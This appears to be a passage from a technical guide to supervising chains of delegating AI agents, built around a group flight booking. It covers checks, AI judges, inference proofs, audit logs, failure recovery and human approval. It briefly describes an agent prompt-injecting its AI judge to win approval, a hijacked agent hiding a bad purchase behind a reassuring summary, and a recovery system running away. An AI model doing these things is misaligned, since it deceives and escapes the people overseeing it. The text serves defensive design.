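Checking the airline's records catches the most problems because those records don't depend on B or C being right. A should find the airline's site itself rather than follow a link in B's reply, which could lead to a forged page. It should also check that the airline has issued each ticket. The contract requires booking references as evidence, but an airline can give out a reference for a seat that is only on hold. A should check again a few days before departure, since someone could cancel a ticket after the first check.

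The lookups save far more than they cost. By the figures A used to compare bids, the expected loss from a failed booking by B is €90 (3% × €3,000). If the lookups reveal two-thirds of such failures early enough to fix them at no extra cost, they save €60 on average for a few cents of computing. A still needs B's signature as evidence that B made the claim, in case the two later disagree.

The airline knows nothing about the meeting, so A's own software has to compare the flights with the contract's arrival times, return times and price limit. Such direct tests are exact and take almost no effort. They work equally well for other tasks with a clear right answer, such as writing code that comes with a good set of tests. However, they check only the listed criteria.

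### Checking a judgement

No database records whether a journey is reasonable or whether B searched hard enough. A can ask an auditor, another AI model or a group of models for an opinion.

An auditor might be a specialised agent, a human expert or a panel. B may be willing to show an auditor the commissions it receives from airlines, which it would never show A. The auditor can then tell A whether B favoured an airline without revealing the commissions. An audit adds a fee and some delay, and it exposes private data to another party. The auditor also depends on B to hand over complete records. If B picks and pays the auditor, A can't be sure that the auditor wasn't lenient in order to be hired again.

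An AI judge is much cheaper. It reads the manager's request and approves or rejects B's proposed itineraries. But judges make mistakes. The one in the *MasDrift* experiments missed about one in six of the lost restrictions that human raters found.

Even a fairly good judge can produce misleading verdicts when most of the work is sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 itineraries have a serious flaw, and the judge catches 80% of the flawed ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It then rejects 40 flawed itineraries and about 48 good ones, so more than half of its rejections are false alarms. It approves about 912 itineraries, of which 10 (1.1%) are flawed, compared with 5% without a judge.

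If the judge has the same blind spots as B, it might catch only 20% of the flaws. Then 40 flawed itineraries get through, and 4.2% of approved itineraries are bad, which is hardly better than having no judge. This could realistically happen, because evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that even rival companies' models share many mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company may help less than giving the judge different information from B's, such as the airline's punctuality records.

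B can also attack the judge with a prompt injection, such as a line in an itinerary that instructs the judge to approve it. A can reduce this risk by giving the judge only times, airports and prices, but then the judge can't read a note saying that passengers need a transit visa.

The remaining option is to ask several agents and accept the majority's answer. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, the agents that gave that answer share a reward. Each agent therefore tries to give the answer it expects from the others, which is naturally the true one if the truth is obvious. But if a wrong answer is more common than the right one, an agent that knows the right answer earns more by giving the wrong one.

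More votes help only to the extent that the voters err separately. Take judges that are each wrong 10% of the time:

| | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% of cases fool every judge | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% |

In the second row, adding judges never brings the error rate below 5%, although each one costs as much as the last. A also has to make sure that no single owner controls three of the five judges.

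### Proving which program ran

A might instead worry that B's owner has swapped the underlying model for a cheaper one since the 130 group bookings. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which model version is running as both technically tractable and commercially useful.

The obvious way to check a result is to repeat the computation and compare the answers. This requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its full input and the random seed it used. Customers of a closed commercial model don't have the weights and often don't have the full input. Even with all three, the answers may differ for innocent reasons. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software and on which requests the server processes together. These small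 differences can change a word, which can then alter everything after it.

Trusted hardware avoids the repetition. When B's program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. To know which fingerprint to expect, A needs either the code or assurance from someone who has inspected it. Such hardware can also keep passport details hidden from the machine's owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect users' data and the company's model weights.

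This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof, but A has to trust the chip. Song points out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on nobody being able to extract secrets by observing the chip's timing or other side effects. It also works only on particular processors, and according to Song it doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, Google's and Amazon's AI chips.

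A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each run, its software expresses the computation as a huge set of equations linking the input, the weights and the output, and builds a proof that all of them hold. The checker tests the equations at randomly chosen points without repeating the run, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

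Until recently this was very slow. *DiFR* (2025) called the overhead prohibitive for language models and cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic released its FlashProve prototype on 2 November 2026. In the company's comparison, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,024 tokens, while an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model.

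The following measurements come from Solberg, from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which introduced the spot check and compared it with the older zkLLM. The hardware and the exact statements proved differ, so the table gives a sense of scale and not a ranking:

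| System | Model size (parameters) | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17–21 s | Yes |
| Spot check | 7 billion | About 0.006 s for one run | 3.4 MB | 0.01 s | No |

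Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Solberg puts the ratio for the 32-billion-parameter model at 41 to 50, and Help Net Security gives about 72 for FlashProve, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. But the price is now low. A proof for 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 US cents, so if C made 50 model calls of that length while booking the flights, proving them all would cost $3.20. It would take one graphics processor 77 minutes, and A would have to download about 7 GB and spend 16 minutes checking the proofs. The price is affordable for an €8,640 purchase, but C would probably have to buy the tickets before the proofs were ready.

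In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. One proof of a whole run is closer to what A needs than 50 separate proofs, although the time depends heavily on the model and the length of the job.

The larger obstacle is that the fastest full proofs cover a special version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports a similar problem with FlashProve in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, where none of 192 replies from the ordinary model matched the provable version's top choice at every position. To offer these proofs, C's owner has to replace the model it already runs with the provable version, and C's track record will then come from a slightly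 different model than the one in use.

Each system also has narrower limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default its proof checks only one token of the reply. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models. Anthropic's team used proof-checking software to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

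Sampling is one way to prove the model that a company really serves. Song has the provider commit to a record of each run and then prove only randomly chosen pieces of it. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half of the computation is bad, ten samples would catch it 99.9% of the time, but a cheating provider can privately retry with new random choices until the samples miss the bad parts. Song's default therefore takes 105 samples from each of three pools. The chance of escaping in one pool is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ per attempt, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts give only about one chance in two trillion of escaping. But the same default tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the work, and stricter thresholds need more samples. The design comes from one independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have tested it yet.

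### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. The trip on which everyone landed at 3.40 p.m. would have passed this check, because C's model chose the cheapest seats, as B had asked.

Cryptography can establish who signed a claim, that nobody has altered it, and that a given program ran, but not that a fare page was accurate or that a flight was a sensible choice. Song explicitly states that the system doesn't guarantee the truth of outside tools' results. The airline could sign its fare data to show where it came from, but A would still need to ask whether the flights suit the staff.

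For most possible problems with the tickets, 12 lookups and a comparison with the contract are therefore more useful than $3.20 of proofs. Proofs are useful for facts that A can't look up, such as whether B still runs the model it used when it earned its reputation.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

If a check fails, the manager will want to know who made the mistake. The task's final state doesn't help, because A, B and C all reported success on the failed trip. An audit log is a lasting record of what each agent received, did and passed on. To trace a failure to one of them, it needs at least the following:

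| What to record | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact message at each hand-off, signed by both sides | Whether A left out the meeting time or B ignored it |
| The contract and permissions in force at the time | Whether C made a poor choice or broke a rule |
| Everything an agent read from tools and web pages | Whether C reasoned badly or had false data |
| The model version and its settings | Whether a change of model caused the problem |
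| Each check, who ran it and what it found | Whether B missed the error or saw a warning and carried on |
| Each action and the outside system's response | Whether C bought the tickets once or twice |

The log also has to be protected from editing by the agent whose misconduct it might reveal. A common method is to give each entry a short code computed from its own text and the code of the entry before it. If B changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it change. B could recompute the whole series, so it should send A the latest code at regular intervals. A can then recognise a rewritten log without having read the original.

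A complete log would contain passport details and trade secrets, so each company can keep its own part and reveal it only in a dispute. It shouldn't replace a passport number with a plain hash of it, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number until one matches. A random identifier that points to a protected record is safer.

Even with a perfect log, two reasonable definitions can assign fault to different agents. *DCFA* (2026) places fault at the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. On the failed trip, that was A's message to B, which left out the meeting time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) places it at the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. After A's message, B could still have asked when the meeting started. But once C had spent €4,920 on non-refundable tickets, only €340 per person remained, and the cheapest fare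 was €410. By that definition, C is at fault, even though it did exactly what B had asked. The companies should agree on a definition before anything goes wrong. *DCFA*'s is more useful for preventing a repeat, because C would have bought the right tickets if it had received the right request.

Finding the responsible step in a long log is hard work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tested three ways of having a language model identify both. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not do well enough to be useful in practice either.

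Those models are now old, and newer ones probably score higher. But in September 2026 *DCFA* still described existing methods as often shallow and less accurate on long logs, because they rely heavily on a model's own reasoning. An accuracy near 54% might help an engineer decide where to start reading, but it would be a poor basis for withholding B's payment.

Structured contracts make part of this search unnecessary. If every agent passes on its contract as separate fields, ordinary software can compare the contract an agent received with the one it sent. It would flag the hand-off where "everyone lands by 09:30" disappeared, without needing a model to interpret the log.

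## Recovering when a delegated task fails

A can check B's report only if it arrives. Suppose C buys the 12 tickets, but the connection drops before its reply reaches B. B waits a minute, then sends the request again. C treats it as a new order and buys 12 more tickets. The agents have now spent as much as €18,000 against a budget of €9,000, even though every ticket was within the €750 price limit.

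An orderly recovery has six steps:

1. Detect the failure. B notices that C has not answered in time.
2. Classify it. B works out what kind of failure this is and whether the purchase may already have happened.
3. Contain it. B makes sure that nobody buys anything else for now.
4. Choose a response, such as waiting, retrying, hiring another agent, undoing the work or asking a person.
5. Restore a consistent state, in which the bookings, the payments and every agent's records agree.
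6. Report upward. B tells A what happened and what is still unresolved.

B went straight from the first step to a retry.

### What kind of failure it is

Besides silence, Tomašev and colleagues list other signs of trouble, such as outages at a supplier, sudden price rises, security alarms, overspending, slow progress and intermediate results that fail a check. Silence is particularly hard to interpret because B sees the same thing whether its request never reached C, C is still working, or C has finished and the network lost the reply. Simply resending the request is safe only if it never reached C.

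An error message may not help much either. Prakash gives the example of an agent that reports only "something went wrong". Ordinary software can't tell from such a sentence whether to try again. A language model can guess, but "booking failed" could mean that C bought no tickets or that it bought nine. The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) therefore replaces the sentence with separate fields for the category of failure, its severity, whether a retry makes sense, and any work already done. It has seven categories:

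| Category | In the booking | Retry? | Severity | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | C's program crashes | Yes | Error | Retry, or use another agent |
| Transport | The connection drops | Yes | Warning | Retry, waiting longer each time |
| Policy | The tickets cost more than the contract allows | No | Fatal | Escalate |
| Capability | C can't book groups | No | Error | Choose another agent |
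| Quality | One itinerary includes a seven-hour wait | No | Warning | Accept the result with a warning |
| Identity | C can't prove who it is | No | Error | Treat it as a failed login |
| Session | The session between B and C expires | Yes | Error | Start a new session |

These categories let software handle many failures without a model, but they don't make every retry safe. Software typically retries after a transport failure such as a lost reply, which is how B ended up with 24 tickets. B also needs to know whether repeating the action would add to its effects, as a repeated purchase could but a repeated fare search would not.

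If two agents can't process a structured message, LDP lets them fall back to simpler formats and finally to plain text. In 40 communication failures that Prakash simulated, agents completed every task with this fallback and 35% of tasks without it. The simulation followed directly from the protocol's rules, so it doesn't show how often the fallback would help agents complete real tasks.

### Stopping everyone who is working on it

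After C goes silent, B should stop buying and ask the airline which bookings exist for the 12 passengers. If the manager calls off the trip, A has to tell B to stop, and B has to tell C.

A2A has an operation called CancelTask. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a client should expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. But A still wouldn't know what C is doing, because B could mark its own task as cancelled while C continues to buy tickets.

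The task contract should therefore require each agent to pass a cancellation on to everyone it hired and wait for their answers. Each answer should list what has stopped, what had already happened, and what the agent can't confirm. If the cancellation arrives while the airline is processing the purchase, C has to check the outcome with the airline. Withdrawing C's token at the same time adds protection if C ignores the message.

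A2A and MCP now handle interruptions quite differently:

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | A has to set its own | The caller should cancel a request that exceeds its limit |
| Cancellation | CancelTask, if the agent supports it | Closing the reply stream for a web request, or a cancel operation for a long job |
| Reconnecting | A can fetch the task's state or subscribe to its updates again | The caller must repeat an ordinary request, but can keep checking on a long job |

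Under the time-limit rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), a progress report may restart the clock, but software should always enforce a maximum wait. Without one, a stuck agent could hold up the trip indefinitely by reporting progress every few seconds.

The July revision also removed the ability to resume a broken reply stream. Under the Model Context Protocol change list, the client must resend the lost request with a new request ID. This is fine for a fare search, but resending a purchase could again result in 24 tickets, and the server can't use the request ID to detect the repeat because the ID has changed. The revision adds no standard label for identifying repeated requests, so the owner of a purchasing tool has to add one to the tool's inputs.

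Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension* makes long jobs safer because the client can use a job's reference to check on it after losing the connection. But if the message containing the reference is lost, the client can't check on the job. The redesigned extension also dropped the operation for listing tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A still has this operation, so A could use it to look for a task whose ID it never received.

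### Retrying without buying twice

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. B's software creates a key for the purchase, saves it before sending anything, and attaches the same key to every attempt. C's software could then work like this:

```python
def buy_tickets(order, key):
    entry = log.claim(key, order)     # only one request can claim a key
    if entry.finished:
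        return entry.result           # a repeat: return the first answer
    if entry.claimed_earlier:
        return "still working"
    result = airline.buy(order, key)  # pass the key on
    log.finish(key, result)
    return result
```

When B retries, C finds the finished entry and returns the original 12 tickets. If the first purchase is still in progress, C tells B to wait.

C could also crash after the airline sells the tickets but before C records the sale. The log would then contain an unfinished entry that doesn't show whether the purchase went through. C needs to contact the airline again with the same key. If the airline recognises the key, it returns the tickets it has already sold. If the airline doesn't support keys, C has to search the airline's bookings for the passengers' names before buying anything.

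The protection therefore fails if any agent in the chain breaks the link between the keys. If C makes up a new key when it retries, the airline treats the retry as a separate order, even if B reused its own key. Each agent should use a fixed rule to derive the next key from the one it received. For example, B's key "trip-41/purchase" could become "trip-41/purchase/passenger-07" when C buys the seventh ticket. Separate keys for each passenger also let C retry three missing tickets without affecting the other nine. If the manager later adds a thirteenth person, that purchase needs a new key.

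Ordinary software should create and attach these keys, because a language model that rewrites its request on the second attempt might change the key too. Clix's A2A service accepts a key in a custom header, or uses the message's ID if there is no key. If the same key arrives again with the same request, the service returns its saved response. Every A2A message has an ID, so other agents could also use it to detect repeats, provided the sender keeps the same ID when it retries. But A has to find out whether B offers this and how long B stores old keys.

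A limit on total spending is a useful second defence because it can block the second set of tickets. However, two €2,000 orders would still fit within the €9,000 budget.

### When every level retries

Idempotency keys prevent duplicate purchases but don't reduce the number of requests. Suppose A tries B up to three times, B tries C three times for each request from A, and C tries the airline three times for each request from B. The airline could receive

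3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls

for one order. With a fourth level it would be 81. If the airline is failing because it has too much traffic, these calls make the problem worse.

Badly chosen time limits create more overlapping work. If C allows 20 seconds for each of its three attempts, it may need a minute. If B gives up after 30 seconds, it will send a second request while C is still working on the first. B's limit has to be longer than the time C needs for all its attempts. A can also pass down a deadline, and each agent can reserve some of the time for handling a failure.

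The simplest remedy for repeated retries is to let only the agent closest to the failure retry. After three failed calls to the airline, C would tell B that another retry is pointless, and B would choose a different response. Waiting longer after each attempt also helps, especially if each agent adds a random delay so that they don't all retry at once.

Amazon's cloud business published an account of an outage in which repeated attempts prolonged the damage. It began in the company's Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025 and involved ordinary automation, not AI agents. Two copies of a program maintained network addresses. The slower copy overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old set. This left DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on, without a working address until engineers restored it by hand.

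Once the database was back, the system that manages Amazon's rental servers tried to re-establish contact with a very large number of machines. Many attempts timed out, and the system queued new ones. Restoring contact with all the machines took about three hours after the database recovered, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. A conflict between two automatic programs started the outage, but the backlog of repeated attempts prolonged the recovery. A chain of agents can have the same problem if C goes down and all of B's 40 customers retry at once.

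### When to switch agents and when to stop

Tomašev and colleagues base the response to a failure mainly on whether the task's effects are reversible. If a reversible task fails, the delegator can automatically give it to another agent. If an irreversible task with high stakes fails, the delegator should stop immediately or involve a person. A can therefore hand a failed fare search to another company without asking the manager, but it should not do this with a half-finished purchase of non-refundable tickets.

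The delegator should also change no more of the plan than necessary. Tomašev and colleagues describe responses that range from adjusting a setting to dividing up the whole job again. If one airline's site is down, B can search the others, but if the manager moves the meeting to another city, A has to start again.

A contract can name a backup. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a clause that automatically passes the task and its payment to the backup if the first agent doesn't prove by a deadline that it has reached a checkpoint. This saves time when C has crashed. But if C has bought the tickets and the network has lost C's proof, the backup will buy another 12. The backup has none of C's records and may use a different airline, so idempotency keys may not help. Before the backup spends anything, B needs to withdraw C's permission and check which tickets C has bought.

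A backup is also less useful if it fails on the same jobs as the agent it replaces. A estimated earlier that B fails on 3% of jobs and a rival, E, on 8%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.24% of jobs. If half the jobs that defeat B also defeat E, both fail on 1.5%, about six times as many. This could happen if B and E run on the same model or both hire C to issue tickets.

A should choose a backup that doesn't share whatever caused the failure. If B misread the fare rules, an agent with a different model may do better, but if B's server is down, an agent that uses the same model on another server is a good replacement.

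Switching agents can itself cause problems. A might move the search from B to E because B is slow, then back to B because E is slower, with each agent starting from scratch. If C fails and B's 40 customers each ask 50 agents for new bids, those agents receive a total of 2,000 requests in a few minutes. They may then send much of the work to the same few ticketing services and overload those too.

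Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods before a task can go out for bids again, slower changes to reputations, and higher fees for frequent re-delegation. But a ten-minute wait could be expensive if the fare expires in five minutes. Keeping a record of who has tried the task and why they failed would be an easier first step, because A could avoid sending it to an agent with the same problem.

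### Undoing work step by step

When a later step fails, the earlier ones may have left the manager with bookings she no longer needs. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle this in 1987. In a saga, a long job consists of separate steps, each with a compensating action that offsets its effects. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write the scheme as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

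where each T is a step and each C (here not the agent) is the compensating action for the step with the same number. If step 4 fails, the system performs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the venue cancels on 9 November, a week after ticketing. A could compensate for its completed steps by starting at the bottom of this table:

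| Completed step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the passport details | Ask the airline to delete them | Copies that A can't find |
| Bought 12 tickets for €8,640 | Cancel them and claim any refund | Most of the cost, if the fares are non-refundable |
| Booked a coach | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
| Emailed the plan to the staff | Send a correction | Arrangements that people have already made |

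A compensating action doesn't erase the original action. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out, nobody can unsend an email. Compensation also becomes harder when several agents work at once. By the time one agent cancels a flight, another may already have booked a hotel room to match it.

Before it starts the saga, A should compare the cost of cancelling everything with the cost of replacing the venue. If another venue in the same city costs €1,000 more, taking it is much cheaper than losing €8,640 of tickets. The step that is hardest to undo should come as late as possible. A could have avoided most of the risk by securing the venue before buying the flights.

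Recovery also requires permission. C's token expired at 5 p.m. on 2 November, so C can't use it to cancel the tickets a week later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that a rule allowing an action should also allow its compensation if the conditions for the action are no longer met. The manager's company could issue a separate token that permits only cancelling these 12 tickets and lasts until departure.

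Researchers have barely studied how to recover when a delegated task fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, found some way of rolling back actions in only 27 of 435 works. None measured how well an agent could undo an external action after its authority had lapsed.

A change is much easier to undo before it takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's planned changes before making them final. In 15 trials with files, the system rolled them back in a median of about four milliseconds. The nearest equivalent for flights is a seat on hold, which B can usually release without losing the ticket price. Once the airline has issued the ticket, what B can recover depends on the fare rules.

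### Can AI agents undo their own mistakes?

Chang and Geng applied sagas to agents built on language models. In their travel example, an agent books two flights, two hotels and a train, and each booking has its own cancellation. Their March 2025 experiments tested plans for a wedding and a family dinner and didn't involve real bookings.

The experiments still showed why an agent shouldn't rely on its model's memory during recovery. In one, a driver reached the airport at 12:40 p.m., and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1 p.m. The model DeepSeek R1 then made a new plan in which the driver set off for the airport at 1:05 p.m., even though the driver was already there. An agent with the same problem could buy the same tickets twice.

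*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery outside the model. The software records every tool call in a permanent log. When a call fails, it retries the call if the fault is temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally undoes the completed steps in reverse order. It reports these actions to the agent so that the agent can continue from the actual situation.

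They compared this system with SagaLLM and two simpler agents, one of which had written instructions for recovering from failures. Each had three attempts at scenarios that didn't mention the failure in advance. In each cell below, the first number is the successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second is the successes with GPT-5.4:

| Scenario | Simple agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
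|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly, and retrying works | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 2 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The flight scenario is a smaller version of the manager's trip, and no system handled it reliably. The newer model failed it every time, even with RAC. Three attempts are too few to establish a success rate, but they give A no reason to assume that a stronger model will clean up after a failed task.

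The comparison also favours RAC in some ways. Perera and colleagues designed the scenarios to test their own system. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code to get it to work, and its developers might have repaired it differently.

Recovery sometimes got out of control. With no limit on computation, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning in the permanent-breakdown scenario, performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions, and used five million tokens before it stopped. In a real booking system, an agent that behaved like this could cancel and rebook flights thousands of times. A therefore needs a fixed limit on recovery actions as well as on retries.

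A high success rate can also include unfinished work. On a set of telephone support tasks, safely handing the problem to a person counted as success. SagaLLM succeeded on every task but fully completed only 2% of them, while RAC succeeded on 99% and completed 99%. Stopping safely is much better than leaving a mess, but someone still has to finish the task.

By default, RAC assumes that a tool had no lasting effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is dangerous, since the action may be missing because nobody can undo the effect, as with a sent email or a non-refundable purchase. It would be safer to treat a tool with no known compensating action as irreversible and require approval before the agent uses it. Perera and colleagues let a tool's owner name the matching undo tool in its MCP description, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". The model would then not have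 to guess, but this is their own addition to MCP, so other software may ignore it.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved record from which an agent can resume. SagaLLM stores the current data, a history of completed actions, and the dependencies between steps. For the flights, B should save how much it has spent, which tickets the airline has issued, and which requests are still unanswered, along with the key for each one.

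The record should be stored outside the model's context window, where it can't be dropped or reworded as the conversation grows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that saving an agent's full context takes more resources as the context grows. B can use fewer by saving only the facts needed to continue.

Loading a checkpoint doesn't reverse anything in the outside world. If B saves its state at 1:55 p.m., buys the tickets at 1:59 p.m. and crashes, the checkpoint still lists the purchase as something to do. *Always-On Agents* warns that the restarted agent may repeat an action or reuse a permission it had already used up. B should save the purchase and its key as "about to start" before it contacts the airline. After a crash, it should check every such entry with the airline before doing anything new.

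### Telling A what is unresolved

Some failures have no repair that B is authorized to make. Suppose all 12 seats are on hold, but the hold on three expires while C is buying the tickets. C has bought nine for €6,480, and the three remaining seats now cost €840 each. Buying them would bring the total to exactly €9,000 but break the limit of €750 per person in B's contract.

B's report to A could extend LDP's error format:

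```json
{
  "task": "trip-41-flights",
  "category": "policy",
  "severity": "fatal",
  "retryable": false,
  "partial_output": { "tickets_issued": 9, "spent_eur": 6480 },
  "not_booked": ["passenger-03", "passenger-07", "passenger-11"],
  "still_running": [],
  "options": [
    "Buy three more seats at 840 EUR each",
    "Send nine people and have three join by video",
    "Cancel all nine tickets, with no refund"
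  ],
  "decide_by": "2026-11-02T16:30:00Z"
}
```

The list of issued tickets keeps A from ordering all 12 again. The empty "still running" list means B has confirmed that C has stopped, so A can act without creating duplicates. The time limit matters because the three seats may sell out while A waits for an answer.

A also can't settle the matter by checking its contract with B, because the strict per-person limit came from A's interpretation of the manager's request. Only the manager can say whether three tickets at €840 are acceptable.

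## Bringing people into the chain

A person can have one of three jobs in a delegation chain. The first is to decide on requests for approval, such as B's question to the manager about the three €840 tickets. The second is to do an assigned task, as H does when checking the venue contract for A. The third is to take over when no agent can repair a failure, which somebody at the manager's company has to do.

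### Forty-eight prompts or two

Suppose A asks the manager to approve four steps for each traveller: choosing the fare, holding the seat, sending passport details and paying. For 12 people, that makes 48 prompts. At 30 seconds each, they would take her 24 minutes, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It happens because nearly every prompt is harmless, so reading one takes time and almost never changes the answer.

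If A asks only about steps that nobody can undo, it no longer asks about the fare choice or the hold, which leaves 24 prompts. Asking about each remaining step once for the whole group reduces those to two. The manager approves sending 12 people's passport details to one airline, and then approves paying €8,640 for the tickets.

### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval behaviour. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, roughly the point the manager would reach by the end of her 48. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

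Anthropic used this study to justify making the automated check the default in its coding agent. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But low stakes alone don't explain why they got worse as the session went on.

In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that A should show the manager 12 itineraries, which she can compare with what she wants, rather than a series of technical steps.

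Being careful in general doesn't seem to do much to stop people from approving agents' actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

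The evidence closest to the manager's situation comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, including some for an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject each action. In another, a model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the person. The last group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

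| Who decides | Prompts per person | Actions outside the task: approved when asked | Actions outside the task: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| A model, which refers doubtful actions | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the actions they had asked to see. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the high approval rates.

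Some of these approvals may have been sincere. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which they may well have found useful. But 12 of the 34 also let it read their private messages. Eighteen prompts are hardly exhausting, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Cutting the prompts to two therefore won't protect the manager unless she understands each one.

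### What an approval screen must show

The ticket purchase is three hand-offs away from the manager, so she hasn't seen the fares or B's contract. She would learn almost nothing from a prompt that shows only C's command to the airline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found 31 in which users had approved something they couldn't properly judge, often because the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

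Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that a request make reversibility clear, and that it separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. They would also let the user reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. For the tickets, the screen could look like this:

| What the manager needs to know | What the screen shows |
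|---|---|
| The effect | Buy 12 return flights for €8,640. Everyone lands at 09:10 and leaves at 18:40. |
| How it fits her request | The meeting runs from 11:00 to 16:00. The price is €720 each, and the limit is €750. |
| What she can't undo | There is no refund after payment. |
| Who will act | Agent C will buy the tickets for agent B, which your assistant hired. |
| What A has confirmed | The airline has 12 seats on hold. |
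| What A has not confirmed | B claims that the fare includes a cabin bag. |
| Her choices | Buy, look for other flights, use another supplier, or call off the trip. The hold ends at 16:30. |

The row on what A has not confirmed may be the most useful, though it is easy to leave out. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, even though they caught far more defects in some than in others. A manager who reads a tidy list of flights could easily feel that she has checked them when she has only read the list.

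A's software should fill in the screen from the airline's records and the contract, because a hijacked C could write a reassuring summary of a bad purchase. Her approval should cover only these flights at this price, with a permission token that stops working if either changes. Even if she approves ten trips in a row, A shouldn't assume that she would approve the eleventh. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may not reflect a stable preference.

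### How many agents one person can oversee

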